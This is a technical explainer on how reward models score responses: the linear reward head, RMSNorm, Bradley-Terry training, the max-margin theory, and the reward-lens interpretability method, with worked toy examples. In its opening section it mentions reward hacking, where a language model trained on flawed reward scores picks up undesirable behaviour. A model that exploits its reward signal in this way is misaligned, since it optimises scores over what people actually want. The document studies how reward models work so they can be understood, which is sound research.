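# The reward direction in reward models: what interpretability methods assume when they read a preference from one vector

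## How a reward model turns text into a single score

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number rating how good the response is. Developers use reward models mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training procedure that turns a model that continues text into an assistant that people like using. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers collect comparisons between answers and train the reward model to predict the results.

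*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on answers that people wrote. They then sample responses to many prompts, ask human labellers which of two answers they prefer, and train the reward model on those choices. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

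The reward model therefore stands in for human judgement during the last step. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares it to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, such as a game or simulator that awards points, except that developers have to learn the scoring system from data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, sycophancy, overconfidence, the styles of particular models and the order of answers. A language model trained on flawed scores can learn undesirable behaviour from them, a failure known as reward hacking. This is a good reason to study how the reward model produces its score.

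### From text to score

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama models that come up most often below, the list has 4,096 entries. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps and updates at each token position.

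The stream then passes through 32 layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions in the text; the MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer works on each position separately. Both compute an output from the current stream and add it to the stream. Since sublayers only ever add, the state after the last layer is a plain sum:

$$h = h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{31}\left(\text{attn}^{(\ell)} + \text{mlp}^{(\ell)}\right)$$

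That makes one embedding plus 64 sublayer outputs.

An ordinary language model multiplies $h$ by a large matrix, the unembedding, to get a number for every token in its vocabulary. A reward model has a much smaller reward head instead. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replaced the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, with a randomly initialised reward head and trained the resulting model on preference pairs. A reward head with a single output is a linear layer with one weight vector, $w_r$, which has one entry for each dimension of the residual stream. The reward direction is $w_r$ treated as a direction in the residual stream.

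One step comes between the stream and the head. The final norm rescales the state to a standard size. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries and then multiplies each one by a learned gain $g_i$ (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

$$\text{norm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries. The score is then

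$$r = w_r \cdot \text{norm}(h) + b$$

where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the products", and $b$ is a constant (some heads leave it out).

The model has a separate $h$ at every token but needs only one score, which it usually computes from the final token. Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documentation describes a standard Llama model with a linear head applied at the last token that is not padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long. Huang and colleagues append an end-of-sequence token to every response and take the score at that token. The final token is a sensible choice because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final token's state can draw on the whole response.

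Lambert describes three other designs. Outcome reward models give a probability of correctness at every token, process reward models give a score at the end of each reasoning step, and generative reward models write out a verdict in words. The question of a reward direction is simplest for the standard design, which has one linear head and gives one score per response.

### From two scores to a preference

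The labels in the training data do not give the score that a response deserves. A preference pair records only that one response beat another, so the training loss has to work from comparisons. Nearly everyone derives it from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired contests. Each item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ and dividing through gives

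$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_c$ is the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ the score of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and larger when it scores below.

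The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 50 to every score would change none of the probabilities, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. Liu and colleagues tried seven other losses on their 27-billion-parameter model, and none beat plain Bradley-Terry on average. The worst was a cross-entropy loss that treats each response separately. With that loss, the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts with one better and one worse response, was 87.6 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent with Bradley-Terry.

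A toy model with three numbers in its residual stream illustrates the whole calculation. Let $w_r = (2, -1, 2)$, $b = -2$, and all the gains be 1.

- The chosen response ends with the state $(1, -5, 7)$. The squares add up to 75, their mean is 25, and the root mean square is 5, so the normalised state is $(0.2, -1, 1.4)$. The score is $0.4 + 1 + 2.8 - 2 = 2.2$.
- The rejected response ends with $(2, 2, 2)$. Its root mean square is 2, the normalised state is $(1, 1, 1)$, and the score is $2 - 1 + 2 - 2 = 1.0$.

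The chosen response scores 1.2 higher than the other, and $\sigma(1.2) \approx 0.77$, so the model assigns a 77 per cent probability to the labeller's choice. The loss is about 0.26. If the labeller had picked the other response, the loss would have been about 1.46, and training would have pushed the two scores much harder in the opposite direction.

### Reading a quantity and intervening on it

The *projection* of $h$ onto $w_r$ is how far $h$ extends along $w_r$, and equals $w_r \cdot h$ divided by the length of $w_r$. In the toy model, $w_r$ has length 3 and its dot product with the chosen response's raw state is 21, so the projection is 7. Many authors skip the division and call the dot product the projection. This is harmless as long as $w_r$ stays fixed, since it only changes the units.

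The *cosine similarity* divides by the length of $h$ as well. It runs from $-1$ to 1 and measures only how closely two vectors point the same way. For the same state it is $21/(3 \times 8.66) \approx 0.81$. What counts as a large cosine depends on the number of dimensions, and this example has only three. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.3 is far from chance.

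The final state is a sum, so its dot product with $w_r$ splits into one part for each term. Suppose the toy model has a single layer, and the state $(1, -5, 7)$ is the sum of an embedding of $(1, 0, 1)$, an attention output of $(0, -2, 2)$ and an MLP output of $(0, -3, 4)$. Their dot products with $w_r$ are 4, 6 and 11, which add up to 21. Splitting a score this way is called component attribution. It is a way of *reading* the model, in which the researcher runs the model as usual and measures its internal values.

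*Intervening* means changing something inside the model, running the rest of it again and checking how the score changes. Suppose a researcher deletes the attention output in the toy model. The MLP now receives $(1, 0, 1)$ instead of $(1, -2, 3)$, so its own output may change too. If it now wrote $(0, -5, 6)$, the final state would again be $(1, -5, 7)$ and the score would still be 2.2, even though the attention output had a reading of 6. With a different MLP, the same deletion could change the score a great deal. The reading is correct in both cases, but it covers only the attention output itself, while the intervention also includes how the MLP responds to the deletion.

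In real models, researchers usually intervene with activation patching, which replaces a sublayer's output on one response with its output on another instead of deleting it.

### The case for one axis

Most interpretability tools for language models end by multiplying an internal vector by the unembedding matrix to find which words the vector makes more likely. A reward model has no unembedding matrix, so these tools do not work on it without changes. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, April 2026), which introduces a software library of the same name, adapts them by using the reward direction $w_r$ in place of the matrix. The paper argues that $w_r$ is "the natural axis" for every interpretability question about a reward model.

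Following that thesis closely, the library projects the residual stream at each layer onto $w_r$ (the reward lens), along with the output of each sublayer. It also compares $w_r$ with concept directions, which are vectors estimated from texts with and without some property, such as formality. It makes the same comparison with the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders, which are models that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few learned vectors. It measures the effect of patching activations as a change in the score.

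Nadaf argues that reward models are in some ways easier to study than ordinary language models. The researcher has to explain one output number instead of a distribution over some 50,000 tokens. Preference pairs already provide matched comparisons, and the researcher does not have to choose or fit an axis because the head contains one. The description of the *reward-lens* library on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, goes further and states that the head's weight vector "defines exactly what the model is optimizing".

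Nadaf reports that attributing a pair's scores to components takes about ten seconds on one A100 graphics card, while patching all 64 sublayers takes about half an hour. The paper classes the lens and component attribution as observational and patching as causal, and the library returns the two kinds of result as different types of object so that users do not mix them up.

Nadaf tests the library on two open-weight reward models, each with 32 layers. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, from Liu and colleagues' series, outputs a single score. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 has 19 outputs for separate objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. For ArmoRM, the library's default direction is the average of the 19 outputs' weight vectors. The tests use about 695 RewardBench pairs per model, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity, though some experiments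 use far fewer.

Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be. Both are built on Llama 3-family models with 8 billion parameters, and 59,539 of the 81,973 preference labels (73 per cent) in Skywork-Reward's original training set came from ArmoRM's scores. The test pairs are not entirely new either. Liu and colleagues produced the cleaned "v0.2" training set by removing pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench, which reduced the number of overlapping prompts from 5,402 to 445. They think the remaining overlap is probably benign.

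### Five claims about the reward direction

The phrase "the reward direction" can carry at least five different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

1. The score is a linear readout of the normalised final state. Take the state at the final token after the final norm, multiply it by $w_r$, add $b$, and the result is the score.
2. $w_r$ is a meaningful direction in the raw residual stream, before the norm. If so, a response whose raw final state extends further along $w_r$ is one that the model prefers, and dividing up that projection among the sublayers divides up the preference.
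3. The direction keeps its meaning at earlier layers. Anyone who projects the stream at layer 15 onto $w_r$ and takes the result for the preference so far is relying on this.
4. The direction keeps its meaning at other tokens. A chart that colours a response word by word, to show where the score rose and where it fell, needs this to be true.
5. What the model writes along the direction causes the preference. On this claim, a sublayer with a large output along $w_r$ is one that matters, and changing it would change the gap between the two responses.

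Only the claim about the normalised final state is true by construction. It holds for any model with a linear head, however poor its scores, and it already held for Skywork-Reward when Liu and colleagues had attached the random head but not yet trained it on any pairs. The other four claims are about what training has produced, so they could hold in one model and fail in another. Some could also hold while others fail in the same model. For instance, the projection at layer 15 might predict the winner of every pair, even though patching the sublayers that wrote it did not change the scores.

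## What the reward head's weight vector determines and what it leaves open

The score is linear in the normalised final state, but most methods built on $w_r$ apply it to the raw residual stream, before the final norm. Whether that works depends on what the norm does and on how much of $w_r$ comes from the preference data.

### Folding the norm into the head

With RMSNorm, the score written out in full is

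$$r = \sum_i w_{r,i}\,\frac{g_i h_i}{\text{rms}(h)} + b = \frac{u \cdot h}{\text{rms}(h)} + b, \qquad u_i = g_i\, w_{r,i}$$

where $\text{rms}(h)$ is the root mean square of the entries of $h$. The gains $g_i$ are fixed once training ends, so they fold into the head exactly and give a new vector, $u$. Anyone who wants a direction in the raw stream should use $u$ and not $w_r$, because the two can rank responses differently. Let $w_r = (1, 1)$ with gains of 2 and 0.5, so that $u = (2, 0.5)$. The states $(2, 0.25)$ and $(1, 1.75)$ have the same length. Their dot products with $w_r$ are 2.25 and 2.75, which favours the second, but with $u$ they are 4.125 and 2.875. The model gives the first state the higher score.

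The division by $\text{rms}(h)$ is harder to deal with, because it changes with every input and no fixed vector can absorb it. Since $\text{rms}(h)$ is the length of $h$ divided by $\sqrt{d}$, the score is also

$$r = \sqrt{d}\;\lVert u \rVert \cos(u, h) + b$$

So the score depends only on the angle between $h$ and $u$. Doubling every entry of $h$ doubles its projection but doesn't change the score. The maximum score is $\sqrt{d}\,\lVert u \rVert + b$, which occurs when $h$ points in the same direction as $u$. LayerNorm, the other common norm, first subtracts the mean of the entries, so the same formulas apply to centred versions of $u$ and $h$, with a different constant.

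### When the longer projection gets the lower score

Take $u = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, and compare two responses whose final states are $h_A = (2, 1)$ and $h_B = (3, 6)$.

| Response | Final state | Raw projection on $u$ | $\text{rms}(h)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 1.58 | 1.26 |
| B | (3, 6) | 3 | 4.74 | 0.63 |

B extends further along $u$, yet A gets twice the score, because most of B's length lies along the other axis. The gap between any two scores splits exactly into a part from the projections and a part from the sizes. Writing $s = 1/\text{rms}(h)$ for each state,

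$$r_A - r_B = \frac{s_A + s_B}{2}\; u \cdot (h_A - h_B) \;+\; (s_A - s_B)\,\frac{u \cdot h_A + u \cdot h_B}{2}$$

In the example, the projection part is $-0.42$ and the size part is $+1.05$, for a total of 0.63. A method that reads only the raw projections gets the projection part right but misses the size part.

If the two final states have the same size, the size part is zero and the projections rank the responses correctly. They also rank them correctly if one projection is positive and the other negative, because dividing by a positive size doesn't change a sign. If the signs match, the ranking flips whenever the state with the larger projection in absolute value is larger in size by an even bigger factor. The ranking flips here because B's projection is 1.5 times A's, but its size is 3 times A's.

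It is easy to check how often this happens in practice, since the check takes two numbers per pair. The sizes might stay close because responses usually end with the same end-of-sequence token, but nothing in the architecture guarantees this.

The gradient shows how the score responds to a small change in $h$. By the quotient rule,

$$\nabla_h r = \frac{u}{\text{rms}(h)} - \frac{(u \cdot h)\,h}{d\;\text{rms}(h)^3} = \frac{u - (u \cdot \hat{h})\,\hat{h}}{\text{rms}(h)}$$

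where $\hat{h}$ is $h$ scaled to length 1. The second form uses the fact that $d\,\text{rms}(h)^2$ is the squared length of $h$. The numerator is $u$ minus the part of $u$ that lies along $h$, so the gradient is always perpendicular to $h$. That has to be true, because lengthening $h$ does nothing to the score.

The gradient also depends on the input. It is $(0.13, -0.25)$ at A and $(0.17, -0.08)$ at B. Raising A's score fastest mostly means reducing the second entry, even though $u$'s second entry is zero.

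The problem is probably less severe in a large model than in this two-dimensional example. The cosine between the gradient and $u$ is $\sqrt{1 - \cos^2(u, h)}$, which is only 0.45 at A. Suppose instead that the stream has 4,096 dimensions and $u$ has length 1. A score 10 above $b$ then requires a cosine of only $10/64 \approx 0.16$ between $h$ and $u$, which gives the gradient a cosine of 0.99 with $u$. As long as scores stay far below the ceiling, $u$ is a good approximation to the gradient's direction. The gradient's length still varies with $1/\text{rms}(h)$, so the same step along $u$ changes the score more when $h$ is small.

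### Adding up the sublayers' contributions

Nadaf describes the final norm as absorbed into $w_r$, but takes $w_r$ directly from the score head's weights and keeps the norm in the forward pass that computes actual scores. At intermediate layers, the *reward-lens* library projects the raw stream without a norm. The paper calls this mismatch a small inconsistency, accepted to keep the account linear and tractable. It says the mismatch affects absolute sizes but not the crystallisation depth, and that it never compares absolute sizes across layers. But measuring crystallisation depth does require comparing layers, because it is the point at which a gap reaches half its final value. The algebra therefore doesn't show that the depth is unaffected, and the evidence for this is Nadaf's report that the depths were insensitive to where the norm was applied.

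The paper also gives a correctness check for component attribution. The contributions of the embedding and all the sublayers, plus $b$, should match the model's score to floating-point precision, and the library's tests check this. But the paper defines the contributions as dot products of $w_r$ with raw sublayer outputs, so adding $b$ to their sum gives $w_r \cdot h + b$, which generally differs from the score, $u \cdot h / \text{rms}(h) + b$. In the toy model from the previous section, the contributions were 4, 6 and 11 and $b$ was $-2$, for a total of 19, while the model's score was 2.2.

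Apart from numerical coincidence, the projection without a norm and the exact sum can both be right in a few situations:

- The model has no final norm.
- All the gains equal some number $k$, and every final state happens to have a root mean square of $k$.
- The code multiplies each sublayer's output by the gains and divides it by the final state's $\text{rms}(h)$ before taking the dot product. Nadaf's formulas for the contributions contain no such factor.
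- The "reward" in the check is itself $w_r \cdot h + b$ and not the score from the forward pass, in which case the check passes trivially.

The usual remedy is to run the model once, record $\text{rms}(h)$, and rescale every contribution by dividing it by that value, treated as a constant. In the toy model this turns 4, 6 and 11 into 0.8, 1.2 and 2.2, and adding $b$ gives 2.2, as it should. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the sublayers for a single response, but it can for a pair, because each response has its own divisor.

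Freezing the norm can also hide part of a sublayer's effect on the score. Suppose the stream holds $(3, 1)$ and the last sublayer adds $(0, 5)$, with $u = (1, 0)$ again. The sublayer adds nothing along $u$, so its contribution is zero when the norm is frozen. But it changes the state to $(3, 6)$, which increases the norm and lowers the score from 1.34 to 0.63.

A researcher could instead let the norm vary and multiply each sublayer's output $c$ by the gradient. The result is

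$$\nabla_h r \cdot c = \frac{u \cdot c}{\text{rms}(h)} - (r - b)\,\frac{c \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

The first term is the frozen-norm contribution. The second subtracts an amount proportional to the share of the state's length that each sublayer supplies. Those shares add up to 1, so the gradient-based contributions always add up to zero. In the toy model they are 0.35 for the embedding, $-0.14$ for attention and $-0.21$ for the MLP. Attention and the MLP have the largest contributions under the frozen norm, but slightly scaling up either one's output alone would lower the score. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, so how much of the preference a sublayer contributes depends on how the norm is treated.

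The same ambiguity appears in *HARVE* (2026), a method that edits the head to make reward models harder to fool. Its reward equation, $r = w_r \cdot h_{\text{final}}$, omits the norm. This is exact (leaving out $b$) if $h_{\text{final}}$ means the state after the norm. But then the directions the method estimates from $h_{\text{final}}$ are directions among normalised states, and the paper's phrase "residual-stream direction" is slightly imprecise.

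### What preference pairs leave undetermined

The training data only partly determine $w_r$, even for normalised states, where the linear formula is exact. Below, $z$ is the normalised final state, $\text{norm}(h)$.

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary offset in the scores can differ from prompt to prompt. If two models were identical except that one scored every answer about cooking 50 points higher, they would have the same loss on every pair. Huang and colleagues set the bias after training so that reference summaries written by people had an average score of 0. This fixes one constant for the whole dataset but leaves the offset for each prompt open. A single response's projection is therefore hard to interpret, because it mixes the quality of the answer with the prompt's arbitrary offset. The offset cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

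The update to the head depends on a difference as well. For one pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_r$ is

$$\nabla_{w_r} \text{loss} = -\sigma(r_r - r_c)\,(z_c - z_r)$$

Each step of plain gradient descent moves the head's weight vector $w_r$ slightly along $z_c - z_r$, and moves it further when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. In the toy model, the chosen response has the normalised state $(0.2, -1, 1.4)$ and the rejected one has $(1, 1, 1)$, so the difference is $(-0.8, -2, 0.4)$. The update multiplies this difference by $\sigma(-1.2) \approx 0.23$ and by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes $w_r$ from $(2, -1, 2)$ to about $(1.98, -1.05, 2.01)$, and the gap between the scores grows from 1.2 to 1.31.

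Each training step adds to the head a multiple of the difference between the states of a pair's two responses, so the trained head equals its random starting value plus a weighted sum of these differences. If no training pair differed in some direction, the head's component in that direction keeps its random starting value, because it has no effect on the loss. But it does affect the scores of a new pair of responses whose states differ in that direction.

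With tens of thousands of pairs and 4,096 dimensions, the differences between paired states may well have some component in every direction, particularly if the rest of the model is also training, which keeps shifting the states. But training changes the head's weights very little in directions where those differences are tiny.

This argument assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use Adam or AdamW, which rescale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. If the only difference is $(3, 1)$, plain gradient descent moves the head along $(3, 1)$, but Adam's first step is along $(1, 1)$ because it roughly evens out the two entries. The head can then pick up components outside the span of the differences, although a weight whose gradient is always exactly zero still does not change.

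Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so it also shrinks the part of the starting vector that the training data doesn't affect. Over enough steps it would erase that part, but reward-model training is usually too short. At a learning rate of 3e-6 and a weight decay of 0.01, about 1,450 steps shrink the weights by roughly 0.004 per cent.

There is also some freedom that no amount of data could remove. Multiplying one gain by 10 and dividing the matching entry of $w_r$ by 10 leaves the model's score for every input exactly the same. The vectors $(1, 1)$, $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.2, 5)$ can all be the reward head of the same model, with gains of $(2, 0.5)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ respectively. Their cosines with the direction $(1, 0)$ are 0.71, 0.97 and 0.04. Rescaling can therefore give the cosine between $w_r$ and a concept direction in the raw stream almost any value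 without changing the model's behaviour.

Using $u$ removes this freedom, because $u$ is $(2, 0.5)$ in all three cases. More generally, stretching the axes of the normalised space by different amounts and shrinking the head to match preserves every dot product but changes the cosines. Multiplying $z$ by a single number and dividing $w_r$ by it leaves the cosines unchanged, since cosines ignore length.

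### How far the head moves

The starting vector's influence depends on how far training moves the head from it. Huang and colleagues follow the set-up of Stiennon and colleagues' earlier OpenAI project on summarisation, and draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. They point out that the OpenAI paper gives $1/(d+1)$ instead, which contradicts its own code. In 4,096 dimensions, the correct version gives a random vector of length about 1, while the misprint would give one about 64 times shorter. A random head of length 1 produces scores with a spread of about 1 before training, if the gains are near 1.

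Huang and colleagues do not report how far their heads moved, but their training settings allow a rough estimate. They trained for one pass over 92,858 pairs in batches of 64, or about 1,451 steps, using AdamW with a learning rate of 3e-6. Adam seldom changes a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step. If every step moved a weight in the same direction by the full learning rate, the weight would move by about 0.0044. A typical starting weight in their largest model, which has 4,096 dimensions, is 0.0156. The head would then have moved by at most about 28 per cent of its starting length, and its final direction would have a cosine of at least 0.96 with the random starting direction. The actual movement was presumably smaller, since the learning rate fell over the run and the steps cannot all have moved the weights in the same direction.

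If this estimate is about right, two training runs that start from different random heads would end with almost perpendicular reward directions, even if the two models ranked nearly every pair the same way. It would therefore be strange to treat either vector as the single axis of human preference in the original language model.

The learned part of the head can be short and still have a large effect on reward gaps, so $w_r$ is not necessarily just noise. Suppose two normalised states differ by a vector of length 30. A learned component of length 0.1 that points along this difference adds 3 to the gap, while a random vector of length 1 typically contributes about 0.5. The rest of the model also trains at the same time and can learn to shift its states along whatever random direction the head starts with. How much the learned and random parts each contribute is an empirical question that is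 easy to study. A developer can save the head before training, then compute the final gaps once with the saved head and once with the change since then.

The estimate applies only to settings like these. A higher learning rate for the head or a much longer run could move the head's weights much further from their initial values.

### Where the head would end up with the states held fixed

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove a result about the direction the head approaches during training. They assume that the hidden states stay fixed while only the head trains, and that some head ranks every training pair correctly. They also assume one-token responses and plain gradient descent with a small enough learning rate.

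With fixed states, training the head is logistic regression on the differences $z_c - z_r$. The theorem applies a 2018 result by Soudry and colleagues on this kind of problem: the direction of the head converges to that of the maximum-margin vector

$$u^* = \arg\min_v \lVert v \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot (z_c - z_r) \ge 1 \text{ for every training pair}$$

($u^*$ is Razin and colleagues' notation and is unrelated to the gains.) $u^*$ is the shortest vector that separates every pair by at least 1. Equivalently, its direction maximizes the smallest gap in the training set for a vector of fixed length.

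The gradient for each pair is scaled by $\sigma(r_r - r_c)$, which is close to zero once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide gap. The pairs with the smallest gaps therefore cause nearly all of the later changes to the weight vector.

Even in this idealised case, the reward direction $u^*$ need not be the direction in which preferred responses usually differ from rejected ones. Suppose 100 training pairs differ by $(3, 0)$ and a single pair differs by $(0, 1)$. The average difference is almost exactly along the first axis, but $u^*$ is $(1/3, 1)$, which points mostly along the second because the one hard pair requires a large weight there. The cosine between $u^*$ and the average difference is only 0.32.

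The theorem holds for any starting head, even though part of the starting vector never goes away. If some head ranks every pair correctly, the loss keeps falling as the head gets longer, so its length grows without limit and the part left over from the random start becomes a negligible share of it. Real preference data contain disagreements and mistakes, so there may be no such head. In that case, the weights generally settle at a finite length, and the leftover part's share does not shrink to zero.

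The proof also has consequences for new responses. After one gradient step on a training pair, the score of a new response with state $\bar{z}$ changes by

$$\Delta r = \eta\,\sigma(r_r - r_c)\;\bar{z} \cdot (z_c - z_r)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The score rises if the new state has a larger inner product with the chosen state than with the rejected one. The words of the new response matter only through the state they produce. Razin and colleagues conclude that how well a reward head generalises is largely up to the geometry of the hidden states, which come from the pretrained language model. After enough steps, the head ranks every pair in a finite test set correctly that $u^*$ ranks correctly.

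They checked this on a small task that asks whether a model agrees with a statement, using 80 prompts for training and 40 for testing. The chosen answers agreed with the statement and the rejected ones disagreed. They computed $u^*$ from the language models' states before any reward training, then took its inner product with the difference between held-out paraphrased answers. The inner product was positive in every case for instruction-tuned models and in about 97 per cent of cases for base models. Agreement versus disagreement is about as easy a contrast as one could choose, so this is weak evidence about subtler preferences.

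Razin and colleagues' experiments did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because they used Adam and trained every parameter. They argue that letting the hidden states change only adds terms to the update, and that the match between theory and experiment suggests these terms do not cancel the effect. That seems fair for the qualitative prediction about paraphrases, but it is less convincing as evidence that real heads get anywhere near a maximum-margin direction. In their general chat experiment, they trained on 2,000 pairs for five passes, in batches of 32, at a learning rate of 1e-6. Over the resulting 313 or so steps, a weight could move by roughly 0.0003. If their heads started with weights of the size that Huang and colleagues use, training barely changed those weights.

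### Reward models with and without a head

The main subject of Razin and colleagues' paper is a comparison between two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model is the standard kind with a linear head. An implicit reward model has no head, and hence no reward direction. Its score is

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, uses this score. Both kinds can start from the same language model and use the same pairs and the same Bradley-Terry loss, so comparing them shows what reading the score from a hidden state contributes.

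For an implicit model with fixed hidden states, training adjusts the unembedding matrix, which has a separate row for each token. The change in a new response's score therefore depends on which tokens the response shares with the training responses, as well as on the hidden states. Training the model to prefer "yes" can lower the score of "certainly". In the theorem's one-token setting, tokens that never appeared as training responses keep their original rows, so the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of such tokens stays at 50 per cent.

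In the agreement task, both kinds of model ranked all the original answers correctly. On paraphrased answers, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing. These are averages over four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and three random seeds each.

The results were less clear on more realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using either 2,000 general chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 maths pairs from RewardMATH. The table gives average accuracy over the six models and three seeds, with 200 pairs in each test set.

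| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better than the implicit ones when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, as the theory predicts. Paraphrasing or translating the chat responses still lowered their scores by almost 9 points. Among models trained on chat and tested on maths and code, the implicit ones scored about 10 points higher, which the theory does not explain.

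Huang and colleagues had found a similar gap on summaries. Their DPO models had lower validation accuracy than ordinary reward models at all three sizes they tried, with four seeds each. One of several causes they suspected was that a linear head can easily learn large changes in reward, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to get the same effect.

Implicit models are unlikely to perform worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation by training models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be much harder than checking one. The implicit models recognised correct routes in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit models' 98.0 per cent, even though they produced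 no correct routes themselves.

The most telling result about the reward direction comes from the explicit models trained on maths. They ranked maths pairs almost perfectly, including pairs from a benchmark they had not trained on, but did no better than chance on chat and code. Their heads still gave every chat response a score, and one could still project any hidden state onto their weight vectors. But the models had learned a direction for preferring correct maths, which carried almost no information about which chat answer people would like.

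## Reading the reward direction at earlier layers

The reward head receives only the state after the last layer, and the training loss depends only on the final score, so nothing guarantees that $w_r$ means the same thing at earlier layers. The idea of reading it there comes from the logit lens, a technique for ordinary language models.

### From the logit lens to the reward lens

An ordinary language model ends with the final norm, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and a softmax, which turns the resulting numbers into probabilities. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed applying these closing steps to the state after an earlier layer $\ell$:

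$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\right)$$

Applying the unembedding to an earlier layer's hidden state gives the prediction that the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. Early layers often give poor predictions, possibly because they store information in a form that doesn't suit the unembedding. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, which fits an affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) for each layer so that the layer's prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

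Nadaf's reward lens adapts the logit lens to reward models. It takes the state at the final token after layer $\ell$ and computes $w_r \cdot h^{(\ell)} + b$. For a preference pair, the quantity of interest is the gap between the two responses, in which $b$ cancels:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = w_r \cdot \left(h_c^{(\ell)} - h_r^{(\ell)}\right)$$

The *reward-lens* library computes this gap after the embedding and after every layer, which takes about five seconds per pair. Nadaf describes the method as the logit lens with $w_r$ in place of $W_U$, but the reward lens also omits the logit lens's normalisation of the state at every layer.

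The crystallisation depth summarises the series of gaps as one number, the first layer, as a fraction of total depth, at which the gap has the same sign as the final gap and is at least half as large. It is undefined if the final gap is close to zero. For example, if the gaps after four successive layers are 1, 4, 2 and 6, the threshold is 3 and the crossing is at the second layer, even though the gap falls back to 2 at the third.

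### The depths in Skywork and ArmoRM

Nadaf measured the depth on every RewardBench pair in the study. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across pairs, along with the average size of the final gap in each model's own units.

| Dimension | Skywork depth | Skywork final gap | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
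| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, the average crossing comes at about the 29th or 30th of 32 layers. Nadaf considers this consistent with a single preference mechanism that the model assembles near its output. He takes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths as a sign of its design, which uses many objectives and weights them differently depending on the prompt.

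Chance fluctuations in early layers may explain the ArmoRM depths. The crossing threshold is half the final gap, so when that gap is tiny, a small fluctuation can cross it. The correctness depths have a standard deviation of 0.34, higher than the 0.29 expected if depths were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The four ArmoRM depths also come in the same order as the four final gaps: correctness has the smallest gap and the earliest crossing, followed by verbosity, helpfulness and safety. The two orders would match by chance one time in 24, so this explanation is only a suspicion, but recomputing the depths for pairs with large final gaps could test it. The lens also uses the average of ArmoRM's 19 output directions, which is not the combination that produces its score.

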